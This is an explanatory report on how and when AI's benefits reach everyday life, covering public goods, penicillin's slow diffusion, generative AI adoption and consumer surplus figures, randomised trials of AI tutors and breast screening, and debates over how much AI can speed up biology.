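# How and when the benefits of AI reach everyday life: treatments for rare diseases, scientific discovery and economic abundance

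## Direct benefits, indirect benefits and public goods

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as answering questions, writing programs or predicting the shape of a protein. The companies that build these systems promise new medicines, faster science and greater wealth. People get some of the gains directly, by using the systems. The larger gains mostly have to pass through laboratories, regulators, insurers, employers and governments first, which takes time and leaves some people out.

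A woman with a rare muscle disease that no drug treats asks a chatbot to explain her latest blood test and draft a letter to her insurer, and it does both within minutes. She is also waiting for a drug, and a company may be using AI to look for one. If the company finds one, she will still need a trial to show that it works, a regulator to approve it, someone to pay for it and a clinic to give it to her. The chatbot's help is a direct benefit, meaning something a person gains by using an AI system or a service that runs on one. The drug would be an indirect benefit, meaning something a person gains from what AI helped to discover or produce and other institutions deliver.

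The same field can produce both direct and indirect benefits. If a patient's hospital uses AI to read her muscle scans, she benefits directly, even though she never uses the software herself. If AI makes her employer more productive and her pay goes up, the benefit is indirect, because the employer decided how much of the gain to pass on.

### Which benefits are public goods

Economists usually define a public good as one that is both non-rival and non-excludable, which is a stricter test than the everyday idea that a medical advance belongs to everyone once it exists. A good is non-rival if one person's consumption takes nothing away from anyone else's. Paul Samuelson described such goods in 1954 as collective consumption goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Richard Musgrave added a separate criterion in 1959, excludability, which is whether anyone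 can keep other people from consuming the good. National defence is the standard example of a public good. A grain of rice is a private good, since only one person can eat it and its owner can lock it up. Fish stocks are rival, but it is hard to keep people from fishing them. A film in a cinema is non-rival (up to a point) but open only to people with tickets, which makes it a "club good".

The idea behind a new medicine is a public good, but any particular dose is not. The encyclopedia makes the same distinction between the idea of a steam engine and any particular steam engine.

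| Benefit | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can an owner or seller shut people out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scientific knowledge | No | No | Public good |
| Eradication of a disease | No | No | Public good |
| A patented molecule (the formula, not the pills) | No | Yes, until the patent ends | Club good for a time, then a public good |
| A dose of the drug | Yes | Yes | Private good |
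| Economic growth | Yes, where it arrives as income | Yes | Not itself a public good, though taxes on it can pay for some |

A patent makes a molecule's formula excludable, but the formula stays non-rival. A second factory could use it without using it up, but the law forbids this. Owners can also exclude others without a patent, by keeping an invention secret. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares two non-rival inventions whose owners made opposite choices about who could use them. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them from rivals for more than three generations. Doctors elsewhere had to do without until 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice. Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin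 invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, took out an "open" patent that let every other carmaker use the design for free.

This report's entry for economic growth differs from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes a thriving economy as something from which everybody profits and from which it is difficult to exclude anyone. That seems right about some side effects of prosperity, such as a healthier population or safer streets, but wrong about income, which is how most people would notice growth. Money that a firm pays to its shareholders can't also go to its staff, and a worker whose job disappears can miss the gain altogether.

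People can benefit from a public good without paying for it, so even worthwhile projects on the scale of eradicating a disease may go unfunded. Suppose two neighbours each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to build. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But a neighbour who pays alone loses 50, while the other gains 100 by listening for free. Each does better by waiting for the other to pay, so nobody builds the station. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and many of them see it as a reason for governments to fund public goods through taxes. Cheaper technology can reduce the problem. If AI cut the cost to 90, either neighbour would gain 10 even by paying the whole bill, though each would still prefer the other to pay.

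### The stages between a discovery and daily life

Knowledge that anyone may use does not put a dose in anyone's hand. For a medicine, six stages lie in between:

1. Research. Scientists find a compound and show in cells or animals that it does something useful.
2. Testing. Doctors try it in people, usually in three rounds. Phase 1 trials check safety, Phase 2 trials look for first signs of an effect, and Phase 3 trials measure the benefit in larger groups.
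3. Approval. A regulator reviews the results and decides whether the maker may sell the drug, and for which patients.
4. Payment. An insurer, a health service or the patient agrees to meet the price.
5. Delivery. Factories make enough of it and clinics get it to the people who need it.
6. Uptake. Doctors prescribe it and patients take it. The word also names a number, the share of people who could benefit from a product and who receive it.

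Other benefits skip some of these stages. For example, a mathematical proof doesn't need regulatory approval, and a wage rise doesn't depend on building a factory. The stages can also overlap. The bottleneck, the stage that limits the whole process, usually matters most, and speeding up the others helps little. If research on a drug takes four years and everything afterwards takes eight, an AI system that did the research overnight would cut the wait from twelve years to eight, and no further improvement in research could shorten it.

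People can be slow to adopt a technology even when it is available to them immediately. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, distinguish deploying a technology from its diffusion, meaning how many people use it, for how long and for what. Their example, a direct benefit, is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

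### Three measures of delay

At least three measures describe how soon and how widely a discovery benefits people. The time to the first user runs from the discovery until the first person benefits from it. The time to half of those who could benefit runs from the discovery until uptake reaches 50%. The share never reached is the fraction of people who could have benefited since the discovery but never did, because they died waiting, could not pay, lived where it was unavailable or refused it.

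A company might treat its first patient within a year of a discovery and still never reach half of the people with the disease, in which case the time to half is undefined. A news report of a first patient is therefore very weak evidence about the other two figures.

All three describe single discoveries. A discovery's latency is the time it takes to go from idea to use. Throughput is the number of discoveries that come into use each year. If AI doubled the throughput of new drugs, the woman with the muscle disease might still wait just as long for hers.

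### Penicillin

Penicillin, the first true antibiotic, is a useful case because its dates are well known and nobody doubts that it worked. Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, returned from holiday on 3 September 1928 and noticed a mould killing bacteria in one of his dishes, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. He published in June 1929, so the idea was a public good within a year. The mould was also free, since Fleming sent it to anyone who asked, according to Gaynes (2017) in *The Discovery of Penicillin*.

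For a decade the discovery of penicillin did little to help anyone. The active substance was unstable, and Fleming's assistants could not purify it. The biochemist Harold Raistrick also tried and failed. By the early 1930s most researchers had lost interest in drugs against bacteria, until the success of the sulfa drugs later in the decade revived it. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford began work in earnest in 1939, growing the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns. In 1940 they showed that penicillin protected mice from a deadly infection. On 12 February 1941 they gave it to Albert Alexander, a policeman with abscesses across his face and lungs. He improved within days, but the supply ran out and he died. If he counts as the first user, penicillin took twelve years and five months to get from discovery to its first user.

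The next problem was producing enough penicillin. British chemical firms were busy with the war, so Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States in the summer of 1941. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, researchers found that corn-steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch, raised the yield tenfold. A mouldy cantaloupe from a Peoria market supplied a strain that made six times as much penicillin as Fleming's. Drug companies learned to grow the mould in deep, stirred tanks instead of shallow dishes. Even so, at the end of 1942 the United States had enough penicillin for fewer than 100 patients. The armed forces had priority. A Boston doctor named Chester Keefer decided which civilians would get the drug, and allowed it only where other treatments had failed.

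American pharmacies began selling penicillin on 15 March 1945, sixteen and a half years after its discovery. A Dutch maker started selling its own in January 1946, and British patients could buy it on prescription from 1 June 1946.

The date when penicillin reached half of those who could benefit is harder to fix than the date of its general sale, but production figures give a rough range. The American Chemical Society puts American production at 21 billion units in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944, more than 6,800 billion in 1945 and 133,229 billion in 1949. If the 1949 output roughly matched what patients could use, the 1945 output covered about 5% of it, and the halfway point fell somewhere between 1946 and 1949, about eighteen to twenty-one years after Fleming's discovery. This estimate is probably too late. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949, which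 gave doctors good reason to use larger doses and treat milder infections, so the 1949 output overstates what patients had needed in 1945.

The share of people who needed penicillin but never got it can't be estimated, even roughly. They include everyone who died of a treatable infection while the drug was still confined to the laboratory, and many who died when it was already curing soldiers. Access also depended heavily on where people lived. Gaynes reports that scientists in France made only enough for about 30 patients before the war ended.

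Patents played a smaller part than one might expect. Chain thought a patent was essential, but Florey considered it unethical to patent a life-saving drug. Britain at the time allowed patents on processes but not on chemicals. Merck, an American drug company, and Andrew Moyer of the Peoria laboratory each filed for patents on production methods, and British scientists ended up facing royalties on a discovery made in their own country. The Dutch firm stayed out of the dispute because it had used its own mould and methods, and its sales eventually added to the supply and lowered prices.

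### Years or decades

There are two competing views of how long AI's larger benefits will take to arrive. The first is that they will come within years of powerful AI. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of the arrival of systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) cites this alongside similar promises from the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and describes its own research group as "cautiously ambivalent".

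Amodei also considers the later stages. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, that a drug with a large effect gets through faster, and that medicines generally do get used once developed. He is more guarded about poor countries. He writes that developing a cure is different from eradicating the disease, and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He is much more optimistic about how soon treatments reach their first users than about the share of people they never reach.

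The other view is that institutions will hold the benefits back for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that benefits come when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. Before that can happen, models have to be turned into products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to change, and each of these steps can only go so fast. In a talk at a World Bank conference, Narayanan said AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." He and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI keeps improving quickly, because earlier technology has already sped up the easy parts of most work and the rest is hard to change. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. Tim Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* makes the point about science, and borrows the comparison of adding lanes to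 a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the queue.

The main disagreement is over whether AI can reduce the outside limits that slow its benefits. Amodei thinks it can, given time, for instance by developing laboratory models good enough to make some human trials shorter or unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so better system design cannot remove them. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

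The early years of penicillin's development support Amodei's side. More than ten of the sixteen and a half years passed before the Oxford team started in earnest, and more capable researchers in 1929 might have saved much of that time. But they would not have built the fermentation tanks. The American government got those built to help win the war, by picking 21 companies from more than 175 and giving them priority for construction materials, and penicillin went from its first American patient to pharmacies in three years. Anyone who expects AI-designed drugs to spread as quickly has to explain who would do the same in peacetime.

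## What people already gain from using AI

Direct benefits skip most of the stages that delayed penicillin. A chatbot needs no factory or prescription, and the free versions need no insurance coverage. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, 2025), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. OpenAI, whose economists worked on the study, put the number of weekly users at 700 million.

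### Who uses AI and what they use it for

The broadest count covers every generative AI product, meaning any that writes text or makes images on request. Microsoft (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used one in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025, as IT-Online reported. The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 70.1%. The United States, where most of the best-known products come from, ranked 21st at 31.3%.

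These figures are estimates that Microsoft makes by scaling up anonymised records of activity on its own software to each country's population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the results are less reliable for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where coverage is limited. In a survey cited in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), 56% of American adults reported using generative AI in late 2025, nearly twice Microsoft's figure. Some of the difference probably comes from people who use AI only occasionally, or on devices that Microsoft has no data on. In the paper's own sample of 1,908 American users, 15% used it rarely and 44% frequently.

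People mostly use AI for ordinary tasks. In the same sample, 83% used it to look for information, 55% for practical guidance and 54% for writing. Nearly half used it for work, and about a quarter had a paid subscription. Chatterji found that non-work messages were growing faster than work messages.

### What the tools are worth to their users

Most AI users pay nothing, so sales are a poor measure of what they gain. Economists estimate the consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. One way to do this is to ask people who already have the product how much money they would accept to go without it for a month.

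Suppose five people use a chatbot, and the smallest payments they would accept to give it up for a month are $1, $4, $10, $85 and $400. Together they gain $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. The average monthly gain is $100, but the median (middle) gain is only $10. If the person who wants $85 pays $20 a month for a subscription, she would also save that $20 by giving up the chatbot. It is therefore worth $105 a month to her, and her surplus after paying for it is $85.

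People find it hard to name such a figure unprompted, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each person to accept or refuse a single offer for giving up every AI chatbot for a month. They drew the offer at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. In the example, two of the five people would refuse $50 and one would refuse $200. Each person refuses every offer below their own figure, so adding up the share who would refuse at each dollar amount gives the average figure.

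The researchers do this by fitting a curve to the answers. The curve gives the chance that a user accepts an offer of p dollars as Λ(α + β ln p), where the logistic function Λ turns any number into a probability and α and β are the fitted constants. The median is the offer that half of users would accept, exp(−α/β). The average is the area, from $0 to $500, under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each offer. Multiplying the average by the number of users and by twelve months gives the yearly total.

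Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson's first estimate, published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025, put American users' surplus from AI at $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue for the main companies (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). That was an average of $98 a month for 82 million users, and *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) puts the total at about 0.33% of the American economy. In later, larger surveys, the average was again $98 in July 2025 and rose to $124.50 in March 2026, while the number of users grew from 99 million to 115 million. Together, these increases raised the annual total from $116 billion to $172 billion. The newest figure, for July 2026, is $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the latest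 growth came from new users.

The median gain in March 2026 was about $11 a month, far below the average of $124.50. The median was higher than in 2025, but by how much is unclear because the paper gives the 2025 figure as both $3.40 and $2.27. The average is much higher than the median partly because 12% of respondents refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for about $60 of the average, or nearly half. Frequent users value the tools most, and income makes little difference among people who already use them.

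Gross domestic product (GDP) misses most of this because it counts what a country produces at the price buyers pay, which here is often zero. GDP can even fall when people are better off. If the woman with the muscle disease used to pay someone $100 to write to her insurer and now uses a free chatbot, she has the letter and keeps the $100, but GDP is $100 lower until she spends the money on something else. GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home, so it doesn't count an hour that a parent saves on planning meals. The sales that GDP does count are small by comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the companies' worldwide consumer revenue at $14.2 billion in 2025, about a twelfth of their March 2026 estimate of the surplus in the United States alone.

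The $183 billion equals about 0.6% of American GDP in 2024. The comparison is loose because GDP leaves out this kind of value, such as the difference between people's water bills and the much larger sum they would demand to live without tap water.

Stated choices have other weaknesses. The offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when real money is involved. The respondents came from an online panel. The $500 cap and the one-month limit both push the estimate down, the second because people can put off some tasks for a month but not for a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any bias is probably similar in every survey, so the growth between surveys is better evidence than the level in any one survey. The method also leaves out effects on anyone other than the user.

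A more basic problem is that people's answers depend on what they believe the tool does for them, and those beliefs can be wrong. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams without it. A version restricted to tutor-style guidance avoided the harm. Students with the unrestricted version might still have wanted a high price to give it up, and a survey would have counted that as a gain.

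### Three trials of AI tutors

Education is one of the few areas where researchers have tested what people gain from AI, as well as what people think they gain. Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out students' scores are. Three large randomised trials reported in 2026 each had a different result.

The best result came from Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half the classes, chosen at random, used the tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it in pairs at a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion. Teachers in the other classes received the same one-day training but taught as usual. Scores rose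 by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classes than in the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and ran the tests.

Students who started out stronger gained more. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) for a student who started one SD above the average, and only about 0.06 SD for a student who started one SD below it.

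Oreopoulos and Low ran their trial for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, they randomly picked one or two of the three grades, where students who were behind in mathematics used the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial sessions. These students' scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (SD) a year compared with the other grades. Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. Neither figure measures the tutor's effect alone, because the comparison grades had neither Khanmigo nor the accompanying practice programme. Oreopoulos and Low found the gains similar to those from Khan Academy without AI.

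The third trial, of 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, found harm (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, October 2026). The university wanted a test before offering its AI assistant to all 40,000 students (Barshay, *Same researcher, opposite results*, 2026). Half of the 30 instructors, chosen at random, added it to their courses for one semester. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations (SD) lower with the assistant. Across all courses they were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Students with the assistant also took part much less in online course activities, and the estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among those who were the first in their family to attend university.

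How much students used the tutor explains part of the difference. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the Gemini classes got at least the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. In Tennessee, almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and turned to it in only 17% of sessions in which they made a mistake. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to start by itself. At Maryland, only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant (paper quoted in Bartanen 2026, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*). At the end of the term, only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it to them.

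The Maryland result is hard to believe as a measure of what AI tutoring does, because only 15% of students used the assistant. If they accounted for the whole 0.29 SD drop, they would have lost nearly 2 SD on average, enough to take a middling student close to the bottom of the class. Perhaps introducing the assistant changed how instructors taught or how students dealt with them. The drop could also be due to chance, since there were only 15 instructors on each side and a few strict graders could shift the average. The trial is stronger evidence that giving students a chatbot doesn't help them than that using one harms them.

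A fourth trial suggests that AI tutors can work at universities. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors built the AI aids they thought would suit their classes, such as practice coaches and role-play exercises. The trial covered 7,200 students over three semesters and measured learning mainly with supervised paper exams. Scores rose by 0.32 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59. Most instructors made students attempt a problem before the AI would answer. The trial was too small to show which designs worked, and most courses were in applied science and mathematics.

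Results also depend on what the AI is compared with. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, whereas many students in the Tennessee comparison groups already had other practice software and small classes. Short experiments in which students spend the whole session learning also tend to show good results. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate-school entrance test. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an average effect of 0.19 SD across 14 other studies, although the gain in its own experiment faded with time. That average is a reasonable guess for the effect of a tutor that students actually use. Access alone seems to help much less, and it can be difficult to get students to use a tutor more. In two trials of an AI reading tutor, described in *Access is Not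 Enough* (2026), nearly half of the children left to use it on their own never did. Adding a human helper to encourage them raised use by only one to four minutes a week.

### Breast screening and medical advice

In medicine, the largest test of a direct benefit is a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software decided whether each scan needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, *Lancet*, January 2026) reports the main result, which is the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI.

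The claim that AI screening leads to 12% fewer missed cancers comes from this trial. The difference is about 11 women out of roughly 53,000 in each group, and chance could easily explain it. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial set out to show that AI is not much worse than two radiologists, with "much worse" defined in advance as 20% more interval cancers, and it narrowly passed that test. ICT&health's headline *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) goes too far, since the researchers reported the number of aggressive cancers only as a descriptive result.

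The evidence is firmer for breast cancer screening. ICT&health reports a trial in which screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A health service short of radiologists could use the saved hours to screen more women or shorten queues, though it could also employ fewer radiologists.

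The trial also shows that some direct benefits take a long time to prove. The last women joined in December 2022, and the main result came out more than three years later because researchers had to wait for interval cancers to appear. The software was already being used on patients during the trial, but health services elsewhere had good reason to wait for the result.

We can't infer much from this evidence about medical advice from chatbots. In the Swedish trial a radiologist checked the software's work. A patient who asks a chatbot to explain her blood test has to decide for herself which symptoms to mention and whether to trust the reply. A chatbot that scores well on medical exam questions can still fail her if she leaves out an important symptom, or if a reassuring answer keeps her from seeing a doctor. A fair test would compare patients who use a chatbot with similar patients who don't,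 looking at both what they do next and how their health turns out. AI that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases raises fewer of these problems, because a specialist can confirm the diagnosis.

### How fast and how evenly the gains spread

Chatbots reached their first users almost immediately, while penicillin took more than twelve years. Reaching half of the people who could benefit takes longer, and the time varies by country. The United Arab Emirates has passed that point on Microsoft's figures, and the United States has passed it on the survey's figures but not on Microsoft's. Worldwide, the share of working-age people using AI rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would reach half by about the middle of 2031. This is only a rough guide, since new technologies seldom spread at a steady rate.

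The gap between rich and poor countries is growing. The table combines the first-quarter figures with those Microsoft (2026) gave for 2025. The Global North is roughly the world's richer countries, and the Global South is the rest.

| Share of working-age people using generative AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
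| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% |
| Gap between North and South, in points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 |

The North's lead grew by more than two percentage points in less than a year, though its share rose only from 1.75 to 1.79 times the South's. Chatterji found that ChatGPT use grew faster in lower-income countries up to mid-2025, which is encouraging, but Microsoft's figures since then show no sign that the South is catching up.

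Heavier use is even more unequal. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of working-age people. In September 2025 this ratio was 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so Singapore used Claude 23 times as much per working-age person as Nigeria. Anthropic also found that countries with 1% higher GDP per head had about 0.7% higher use by this measure, but income may not be the cause, since richer countries also have more office work and better internet connections. In January 2026 Anthropic found that use was still uneven across the world but was becoming more even across American states.

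Many AI products are free, but Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they would need to use them. Even after allowing for income and internet access, use is also lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text. AI companies can make their models better at Lao or Chichewa, but power lines and mobile networks depend mostly on governments and utilities. Billions of people therefore can't get even the direct benefits of AI until those institutions build this infrastructure.

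## From AI research results to usable products

Most indirect benefits begin with research, which AI companies expect their systems to speed up enormously. How much sooner patients and consumers benefit depends on how much of the total wait is research and whether better research also improves the later stages.

### Amodei's forecast and McCarty's reply

In 2024, Amodei forecast 50 to 100 years of biological progress within five to ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI". He means a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners and could work alone for weeks and run as millions of copies, each ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He expects it to act as a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments and directs the people and robots who carry them out, rather than just analysing data.

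He bases the forecast on an idea from economics. The marginal return to something is the extra output that one more unit of it brings, and this depends on what else is available. An air force with spare planes gains from more pilots, but one that has run out of planes does not. Amodei applies this to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task. He lists five factors that can limit the "marginal returns to intelligence":

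- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and smarter physicists would have much the same problem.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
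- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and some experiments would harm people.
- Physical laws. No amount of intelligence will make a signal travel faster than light.

He still expects a large speed-up, because he estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR or mRNA vaccines, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He guesses that powerful AI would increase the rate of such discoveries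 at least tenfold.

He stops short of predicting a hundredfold speedup because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and because animal experiments and new laboratory equipment take time and rarely work on the first try. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Although the first requires an average rate at least as high, a single year leaves no time for one experiment to build on another.

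In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply published soon after the essay, the biology writer Niko McCarty agrees that slow experiments and the complexity of cells are the main obstacles in the laboratory, but thinks biologists must make progress on both before AI can reach its potential. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a step in most molecular biology, takes up to a week, and human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has been flat or rising since 2020.

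Cells are also hard to predict. Biologists can't tell whether a gene from a common laboratory plant will work in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. When researchers deleted Akt1, an important gene, from mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. McCarty also quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months finding out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. A more intelligent system might have suspected the gasket sooner, but someone would still have had to check.

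The two disagree mostly about what has to come first. Amodei expects AI to invent the faster tools, while McCarty thinks AI models of the cell need data that only better tools can collect. CRISPR is good evidence that biologists sometimes overlook the importance of what they have already found, but weaker evidence that a smarter researcher would have recognized its importance in the 1980s, since biologists knew thousands of other odd facts about bacteria and most of them led to nothing useful. McCarty discusses only laboratory work and leaves clinical trials to others.

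### How much a faster stage shortens the wait

The effect of speeding up one stage is easy to calculate. Suppose a share *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster. The rest, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before, and the faster part shrinks to *p*/*s*. The whole process therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Speeding up one stage of a process has a limited effect on the total time because the other stages take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a drug takes twelve years to reach patients and research accounts for five of them, making research ten times faster cuts it to half a year but leaves the other seven years unchanged. The wait falls to 7.5 years, which makes the whole process 1.6 times as fast. If research became a hundred times faster, the wait would still be just over seven years.

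For the whole process to become ten times faster, the stages that AI can't speed up would have to fit into a tenth of the original time, or about fourteen months out of twelve years. Amodei thinks a drug that works extremely well could get through in about a year, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 did. But according to the formula, a typical drug couldn't get through anywhere close to ten times faster unless the trials change too.

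In November 2026 Anthropic's economists estimated how these limits vary between sciences. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with Claude, and the company also surveyed 528 scientists. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that if AI took over every part of research except the physical work, output would rise 15 to 16 times in some fields, such as mathematics and computing, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science. Researchers in those laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks.

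When physical work takes 40% of the time, the formula gives a maximum speed-up of 2.5 times, which is less than Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic's estimate is probably higher because its model holds the research budget fixed, so laboratories can put what they save on analysis into more experiments. They would finish more projects, but no single experiment would end sooner.

If researchers everywhere adopt AI as it is now, the model gives 1.96 times the output in computing and 1.41 times in chemistry. Radar Digital points out that these are simulations that don't fully count the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of ideas. The quality of ideas could matter a great deal, since the surveyed scientists considered generating ideas the most important activity for new discoveries, but that activity made up only 4.2% of scientific sessions in Claude.

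### More drugs, but no sooner

A process can produce more without any single product arriving sooner. Suppose companies start trials of 100 drugs a year and 10% succeed. If AI helps companies choose better drugs and the success rate rises to 30%, 100 trials yield 30 new drugs instead of 10. Throughput triples, but latency stays the same because each successful drug still spends as many years in trials.

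Amodei makes a similar distinction when he writes that experiments have a "latency" that nobody can remove, though "massive parallelism" may still be possible. His forecast of a century of progress in ten years is mainly about throughput. It could mean hundreds of projects running side by side, each taking most of the decade.

Higher throughput can still shorten the wait for a particular disease, because most drugs fail. If companies test drugs for the woman's muscle disease one after another, and each attempt takes seven years and has a 10% chance of success, finding a drug that works takes ten attempts on average, or 70 years. With a 30% chance, it takes between three and four attempts, or about 23 years. Real failures often end sooner than successes, so both figures are too high, but the ratio between them is roughly right. If companies instead tested three drugs at once, the chance that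 at least one would work is 27% at the lower success rate and 66% at the higher one.

AI would therefore help more by raising the success rate than by speeding up research. In the twelve-year example, instant research would give a one-time saving of five years. In a disease where most attempts fail, tripling the success rate would save decades, even if trials took as long as they do now.

### What scientists report so far

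The best evidence on how AI is changing research comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The study surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

But not all of the extra research has led to tested results. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, over the past two years. Among the scientists who save time, 46% also spend more than a quarter of it checking AI's work, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves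 seven hours.

If experiments are the bottleneck, the backlog of untested ideas should grow. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten ideas a year and can test all ten, and then AI doubles the number of ideas to twenty. After three years, the laboratory still tests ten ideas a year, but thirty are waiting, and a new idea at the end of the queue will wait three years for its test.

The laboratory could do better by testing its most promising ideas first. Whether a backlog is good or bad therefore depends on how well scientists, or AI systems, can pick the ideas worth testing. Codreanu and colleagues found one discouraging sign, a tilt toward safer questions. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers.

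Robots might shorten the queue for laboratory experiments. James Zou of Stanford University, who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that today's automated laboratories are mostly limited to "some chemistry experiments" and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

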